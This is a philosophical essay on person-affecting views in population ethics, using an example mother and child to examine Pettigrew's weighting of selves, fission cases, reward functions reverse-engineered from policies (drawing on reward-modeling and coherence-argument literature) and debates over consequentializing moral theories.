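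Bargaining with a later self who may never exist raises the same problem as the original question of whether to count a possible person, and the possible answers have the same drawbacks.

Pettigrew's theory instead judges each outcome only by the selves who would exist in it. He compares a person to a corporation made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self supplies the probabilities, since her beliefs should already take account of what she knows about her other selves' beliefs. To value an outcome, she takes a weighted average of the utilities that all the selves in it would assign to it.

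He uses this approach to solve a version of the non-identity problem. Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about age 40. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. She expects to love whichever child she has, and so to be glad that she had that child instead of the other. Pettigrew argues that this future gladness is irrelevant, because it depends on how the mother of one child would rate having had the other. He counts only how highly each possible mother would value life with her own child. Those values are equal, so the choice depends on Deborah's present preference for the child without the risk, and she should wait.

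The later selves' values aren't equal when Ann chooses between having Bea and having no child. Give morning Ann a weight of w and evening Ann a weight of 1 − w. Both childless selves score their outcome at 10, so the average is 10. If Bea exists, the average is (1 − w) × Ann + w × (Ann + Bea), which simplifies to

U = Ann + w × Bea

With equal weights, no child scores 10, Bea at 3 scores 11.5 and Bea at 8 scores 14. Ann got the same scores when her default policy was to toss a coin. Keeping the same weights on both days meets Strotz's condition for harmony, but Ann is no longer neutral about having Bea. As before, she has the injection only if Bea's weight is above 0.2, and at any such weight she would give up more than 1.6 units of her own welfare to have a child at 8.

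The result also depends on the zero point of the mother's scale. Shifting an agent's utility function by a constant ordinarily doesn't change her choices. Here, though, the mother judges only the outcomes that contain Bea, so subtracting 5 from all her scores changes how those outcomes compare with having no child. With equal weights, Bea at 3 then scores 9, Bea at 8 scores 11.5, and no child still scores 10. Choosing the constant amounts to choosing a neutral level for new lives. One could instead subtract Bea's expected welfare, which would make all three outcomes tie, as the corrective reward did before the birth.

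### How much weight each self deserves

As Burri points out, Pettigrew's theory places no rational constraint on the weights except that they add up to 1. But Pettigrew suggests that it may be more reasonable to give another self more weight if the present self benefits from her sacrifices, shares memories and beliefs with her, or has similar values.

Ann will remember this evening very well tomorrow, which favours giving morning Ann a high weight, but the difference in their values favours a lower one. If we measure that difference by comparing the scores the two selves give the same outcome, it is 3 if Bea lives at 3 and 8 if she lives at 8, so the mother's weight would be lower when Bea is happier. This could violate Pareto. If the weights were 0.4 and 0.1, for example, (10, 3) would score 11.2 and (10, 8) only 10.8. Comparing the selves' whole utility functions would avoid this, because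 the mother has the same function in both outcomes.

The average can also change when the outcomes are described in more detail. In Pettigrew's example, he is deciding whether to adopt a child, Sophie. If he considers only whether he becomes her parent, adopting her scores 2 and not adopting her scores 1. If he also distinguishes between Sophie being an introvert and being an extrovert, and allows for how his later selves will feel about each, adopting her scores 0. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of his selves will ever care about. Evening Ann would therefore have to include Bea's welfare in her descriptions, even though she doesn't care about it herself.

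Pettigrew doesn't require anyone to keep the same weights for life. He thinks equal weights are the only principled weights to fix, but that they would alienate a person from her decisions by giving remote selves as much say as her present self. But if each self gives herself extra weight, the weights shift over time and preferences can reverse.

For example, someone prefers the musical *Hamilton* in the morning and *In the Heights* in the afternoon. In the morning she pays for a ticket to *Hamilton*, although she could have had one to *In the Heights* for free. In the afternoon she pays again to swap. Pettigrew accepts that she loses money but denies that she is irrational. She may never receive that pair of offers, and no fixed preference would serve both her morning and afternoon selves better in every situation.

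Part of this defence applies to Ann. If she had always counted Bea, she would have the injection even when no operation was available, and by evening Ann's values that is worse than skipping it. But Ann's predicament doesn't depend on a rare pair of offers. She risks the same loss whenever helping a child before birth takes a smaller sacrifice than helping afterwards. And when she ends up at (8, 8), both selves agree that (10, 8) would have been better, so she can't excuse the result by pointing to their different standards.

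### When one person has two successors

For simplicity, Pettigrew assumes that every outcome contains the same number of selves, which resembles population ethics with a fixed population. In fission cases, one person divides into two, so the number of selves can vary. These cases also raise a question for all the remedies, because each relies on identifying Ann's later selves.

Elliott Thornley uses such cases to argue against person-affecting views. Surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have all her psychological features. Without the operation, Anna has 80 units of welfare. With it, she has 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty each have 100 afterwards.

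If Lefty and Righty count as extra people, a view that ignores extra people implies that the split should not go ahead, because only Anna's welfare counts and it falls from 80 to 70. But if Lefty alone had survived, the operation would have been good for Anna, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival as well could make it bad for her. There is also no reason to count one successor and ignore the other, since they could be alike in every relevant respect.

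Counting each successor at half weight seems a natural compromise, much like giving Bea part weight. Thornley tests it with two more ways of splitting Anna. (The last column is added here.)

| Option | Anna before the split | Lefty | Righty | Total at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | none | none | 80 |
| Uneven split | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Even split | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

The uneven split seems better for Anna than no split. She would have a total of 100 with Lefty as her only successor, and adding Righty's good life takes nothing away from that. The even split seems better still, because its total is higher and the successors are equally well off. Yet the half-weight rule ranks both splits below no split, so following a view meant to protect Anna would mean choosing the option that is worst for her.

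The remaining possibility is to count both successors in full. Thornley argues that person-affecting views then face the problems they were meant to avoid. Views that add up welfare and require the best outcome favour making happy successors. They can require people with wonderful lives to split into a vast number of successors whose lives are barely worth living. They can also require enormous sacrifices now for a tiny chance of a huge future population that descends from us by splitting.

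A defender can reply that splitting benefits the original person, whereas creating Bea benefits nobody who already exists. Thornley answers that if we had to choose between relieving one person's suffering and splitting a different, happy person to create another happy successor, the view could require us to choose the split. Thornley finds this at least as implausible as creating a new happy person instead of relieving suffering. The defender's reply still has some force because a person-affecting theorist can say whom the split benefits, but it doesn't explain why that benefit should take priority over relieving the suffering.

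The same choice about successors affects the remedies for Ann. If she freezes her function with only her own name on the list, she still has to decide whether two future people could both be Ann. If both count in full, she may have reason to divide repeatedly. If neither counts, her function gives no weight to what happens to them after she divides. In a bargain, two successors might have one seat each or share one. If each has a seat, Ann could increase her influence over the agreement by dividing into selves who share her present values.

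Thornley also has some sympathy for a shorter argument, which the fission case doesn't depend on. There may be no fact about who is identical to whom until we stipulate one, and our obligations can't depend on a stipulation. A defender might avoid questions of identity by caring about successors in proportion to their psychological connection with people alive now, an approach similar to Pettigrew's weights. Lefty and Righty would then each have a strong claim. But Bea shares no memories, beliefs or values with anyone alive this evening, so the proposal gives Ann no reason to have the injection for Bea's sake.

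## Rewarding exactly the right history: why some function always fits

Freezing, compensating and bargaining are all attempts to make Ann's evening and morning selves agree. In the LessWrong post, Krueger also remarked that one can work backwards from any policy to a reward function. That seems to make these attempts unnecessary, because a person-affecting policy should have such a function too, even if the agent's preferences appear to reverse overnight. In support, Krueger cited a paper co-written a year earlier.

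Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an artificial agent to maximise it. They hoped that the right function could rule out every kind of behaviour the user wouldn't want, and they justified this ambition with a short existence proof:

1. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as it should, and suppose H isn't empty.
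2. Every few steps, reward the agent if its history belongs to H, and give it nothing otherwise.
3. Any policy that earns the most reward will then produce a history in H with probability 1.

Leike and colleagues call this reward function a trivial example. Besides a non-empty H, the last step needs a policy that keeps the agent in H however chance events turn out. No such policy would exist if H contained only histories in which a fair coin lands heads. The requirement seems modest when H stands for good behaviour.

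The same method works for Ann. In the overnight case she skips the injection, has the operation in the morning and ends at (8, 8), though the injection would have given (10, 8). Let H contain only this history, so that it scores 1 and every other history scores 0. In the evening, only skipping the injection keeps a score of 1 possible, and in the morning, having the operation achieves it. Both selves maximise the same unchanging function, so Ann is consistent by definition, although her welfare is still 8.

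A different H would fit the round of trades that left her childless and half a unit worse off. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any behaviour is compatible with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks the resulting history highest. Its companion essay, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, applies this to a creature that just twitches.

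Some functions over histories are sensible, though. AI Impacts observes that an airline could claim to have money-pumped a customer who paid to end up back at home, but the customer wouldn't be worried, because she wanted the trip.

Krueger's respondent conceded that one could always reverse-engineer a function over world-histories to cover both tonight's indifference and tomorrow's concern. The respondent still worried about bets and self-modifications that the agent would later regret, and asked whether Krueger had in mind a particular use of indifference that would avoid them. Reverse-engineering a function does not avoid them by itself. If the function expressed what Ann wants, she would look back on (8, 8) with satisfaction, so if she regrets it, the function describes only what she does. Changing her so that she sincerely wanted that history would be as drastic as the pill that froze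 her evening values.

### What a useful function has to do

If every course of action passes the test of consistency over histories, passing it is no evidence for a view. To learn something about the person-affecting view, we need a function that ranks outcomes by features that matter on that view, such as who exists and how well their lives go. The function must also rank outcomes in cases we didn't use to construct it.

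Ann's perfect-score function does neither. If the hospital cancels the operation, no history still open to her scores 1, so the function ranks all her remaining options equally, including neglecting Bea.

The function handles risk just as badly. One gamble gives Ann a 51 per cent chance of the favoured history and a 49 per cent chance of misery for both of them. Another gives her a 50 per cent chance of the favoured history and a 50 per cent chance of a history that differs only in the colour of the hospital curtains. The first gamble scores 0.51 and the second 0.50, so by this measure she should take the first.

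A longer list could award a point for each act that matches Ann's policy in every situation she might face, so the function would also cover what she should do if the hospital cancelled. But to write that list, someone would first have to know what Ann should do in each situation according to the view, and they would then have no need for the function.

Leike and colleagues face a practical version of this problem. They say a lookup table could represent the correct reward function, given unlimited data of the right kind. In practice, the reward model must learn from a reasonable amount of feedback and generalise correctly to situations the agent has never visited, and they treat both as open challenges. They also set aside the question of whose preferences the agent should serve, and claim only that their approach is neutral between ethical theories. Their proof was not meant to show that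 any particular theory is sound.

How much a function may take into account makes all the difference. If it can use only people's welfare levels, Broome's proof applies, and no function is neutral about Bea at 3 and at 8 while preferring 8. If it can use anything whatever, some function fits whatever Ann does. There is something worth having in between. A world-history includes the options Ann had, so a function over histories can express the rule that she may have Bea or not, but mustn't leave her at 3 when she could have had 8:

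U = 0 if Bea lives at 3 when Ann could have given her 8, and U = 1 otherwise

When all three outcomes are available, no child and Bea at 8 tie at 1, and Bea at 3 scores 0. When the only alternative to Bea at 3 is no child, both score 1. Harm-minimising theories, which needed a new function for each set of options, can also use a single function over histories. Such a function applies to new cases and uses a feature that a person-affecting theorist can care about. It is the most useful thing the reverse-engineering argument offers a defender.

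### How finely to describe an outcome

The new function treats "Bea at 3, with nothing better available" and "Bea at 3, when she could have had 8" as different outcomes. Broome warned against making such distinctions too freely. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home.

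These preferences are circular. But Maurice can say that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and harmless when the alternative is Rome. He then has four outcomes, which he can rank without a circle. From best to worst, they are home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

Broome worries that anyone can do this with any preferences. If people may split outcomes as they please, transitivity no longer rules anything out. He calls this the emptiness problem and suggests two remedies. One is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction, but require indifference between outcomes when the difference gives no reason for a preference.

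Either remedy rules out Ann's perfect score for (8, 8). The operation and the injection differ, but nothing about the operation makes it rational to give up 2 more units of welfare for the same result. The distinction between the two ways of having Bea at 3 is more likely to be justified. A defender can say that Bea has a complaint against her mother in only one of the cases, but a critic will answer that her life is equally good in both. Broome's remedies don't settle that dispute, which is the original dispute about person-affecting views.

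Mogensen raises a further difficulty for defences that make value depend on the options. Outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them. Suppose a virus that nobody could have prevented determines whether Bea lives at 3 or at 8. No one had a better option, so the function scores both lives at 1, yet 8 seems obviously better. Mogensen makes the same point about existence. If it would be better for an extra happy person to exist when nobody caused it, it is hard to see why it would not be better when someone did. The defender can reply that the function is a guide to action and doesn't measure how good unchosen events are. It would then rank Ann's acts but leave open the value of the outcomes.

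### Can every moral theory maximise something?

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about consequentialism, the family of theories on which an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialize" a rival theory is to build whatever matters according to that theory into the ranking of outcomes. For example, if a theory forbids breaking promises, we rank outcomes containing a broken promise lower. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this works for any plausible theory.

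Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that it has limits. Brown takes the core of consequentialism to be that there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds, and that the right options are always those at the top of it. He proves that a theory has this form if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** when two agents face the same options, the same options are right for both.
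- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option is always right.
- **Dominance:** if one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the second is wrong in every choice that includes the first.

To see why these conditions are enough, we can rank any two outcomes by which is right when they are the only options. Since at least one is always right, the ranking is complete. If the ranking isn't transitive, then for some A, B and C, A is at least as good as B, and B as C, but A isn't at least as good as C. With only A and C available, C is right and A is wrong, so by dominance A is also wrong when all three are available. If B were right among the three, dominance would make A wrong against B alone, which contradicts the first comparison. So B is wrong. If C were right among the three, dominance would make B wrong against C alone, which contradicts the second. All three options are therefore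 wrong, which is a moral dilemma.

Brown doesn't discuss person-affecting views, but together these views violate all three conditions. The rule that Ann may have Bea or not, but mustn't needlessly leave her at 3, violates dominance. When all three outcomes are available, having no child is right and having Bea at 3 is wrong, but when those are the only two options, both are right. The present-people view violates agent neutrality if we treat Ann's morning and evening selves as two agents, since evening Ann should choose (11, 3) over (8, 8) and morning Ann should do the opposite.

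A simple form of actualism leads to dilemmas in which, whatever someone does, they should have done the other thing. Suppose having a child, Bea, would raise Ann's welfare from 10 to 11, but Bea's welfare would be −5. If Ann has Bea, both of them count and the total is 6. Having no child would have been better, with a total of 10 (counting Bea's absence as 0). If Ann has no child, only Ann counts, and having Bea would have been better because Ann would be at 11 instead of 10.

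One could respond by letting the ranking vary with the agent or with the set of options. Brown objects that such a theory no longer fits exactly one ranking. It requires me to compare outcomes for me, and you to compare outcomes for you, but nothing in it determines how my outcomes rank against yours. He doesn't think this makes these theories incoherent, but he thinks their defenders should deny that "the good" exists, if that means one thing that everyone ought to maximise. Krueger could accept several suitable functions, since he only needed one.

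The reverse-engineering argument can also get around the theorem. Dominance compares two choices that contain the same worlds. If the description of a world includes the options the agent had, no world can belong to two different sets of options, and dominance rules nothing out. Brown admits that agent neutrality would likewise be an empty condition if no two people could ever choose between the same worlds. So whether a theory resists restatement depends on how finely we describe outcomes, which brings back Maurice's problem.

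The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes other replies to Brown. James Dreier accepts that consequentialism excludes dilemmas, but thinks theories containing them are implausible. Martin Peterson would accommodate dilemmas with a circular ranking, in which every option ranks below some other option. A circular ranking doesn't help Krueger, who needs a utility function.

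The encyclopedia also distinguishes two ways of constructing the ranking. One puts the outcomes of permitted acts above those of forbidden acts, whatever ranking results. This is close to Krueger's suggestion, and critics call the resulting rankings gimmicky. The other starts from our judgements about acts and about which outcomes an agent ought to prefer, and revises both until they fit together. This second method would rule out Ann's perfect score for (8, 8), because hardly anyone thinks she ought to prefer (8, 8) to (10, 8). It might allow the function that penalises needless shortfalls, since a mother plausibly ought to prefer not to have left her daughter worse off for nothing.

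S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether we should restate a theory as more important than whether we can. Whether we should depends on the purpose. Seth Lazar restates his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when information is imperfect, and a gimmicky ranking does no harm there. But applying decision theory requires the sizes of the scores to be meaningful, as the gamble with the hospital curtains shows.

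Someone who wants the function to explain why Ann acts rightly needs more than a function that fits. W. D. Ross held that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because breaking them is wrong. Similarly, if Bea at 3 scores 0 because Ann has wronged her, the score depends on a moral verdict and can't also explain it. Paul Hurley's *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further and argues that even standard theories such as Kant's can't be turned into a version of consequentialism that has real content and gives the same verdicts.

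### Population ethics as aesthetics

Krueger's respondent would probably find much of this irrelevant. The respondent thinks a decision-maker assigns utility when thinking about ways the world could be, rather than people having it inside them, and that population ethics is therefore a kind of aesthetics. On this view, it is fine to have a preferred standard of living for future people, or to value population in a way that isn't proportional to its size.

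The claim about utility is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Whether Bea lives at 3 or at 8 is a fact about her life, no matter who evaluates it. A philosopher who believes in moral truths can agree that Ann assigns the utilities and still think she assigns them badly. To rule this out, the respondent needs a separate argument that no standard applies to Ann's evaluations except her own.

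If there is such an argument, several objections lose their force. Ann no longer has to accept Pareto as an axiom, and she makes no mistake if she doesn't care whether Bea lives at 3 or at 8. To defend a neutral level of 5, she need only say that she likes it. The impossibility theorems become lists of things that nobody can want all at once. Bea's complaint also gets weaker, perhaps too weak, because if she grows up at 3 and asks why her mother didn't take the vitamin, Ann can answer only that their tastes differ.

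Broome's proof still holds, because it is a matter of logic and applies to tastes as much as to moral beliefs. The loss in the overnight case also remains, because it is a loss by Ann's own standards.

This criticism assumes that tastes have to fit together. David Hume held that no preference is in itself contrary to reason, and Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of Humean. Extreme Humeans stop at Hume's claim, while moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as those that go round in a circle. The respondent seems to be a moderate, since an extreme Humean would have no reason to object to an agent who works against their own future self.

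Broome argues that the moderate position collapses. Without some rule about which outcomes count as different, consistency forbids nothing, and such a rule would imply that certain preferences are irrational in themselves. Mamou disagrees, arguing that decision theory assumes a description that already captures what matters to the agent. The theory doesn't determine whether a given description is right, but the agent's own concerns can.

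Dreier proposed a test of this kind for Maurice, who imagines choosing between mountaineering and the version of staying home in which the alternative is Rome. If he would stay home, he cares about what he is turning down, and his four outcomes are genuine. Mamou constructs cases in which the test gives the wrong answer, so it provides evidence at best.

All the evidence indicates that Ann doesn't value the longer route for itself. If either of her selves could choose directly between (8, 8) by way of the operation and (10, 8) by way of the injection, she would take the injection. The function that gives the longer route a perfect score therefore doesn't represent her preferences.
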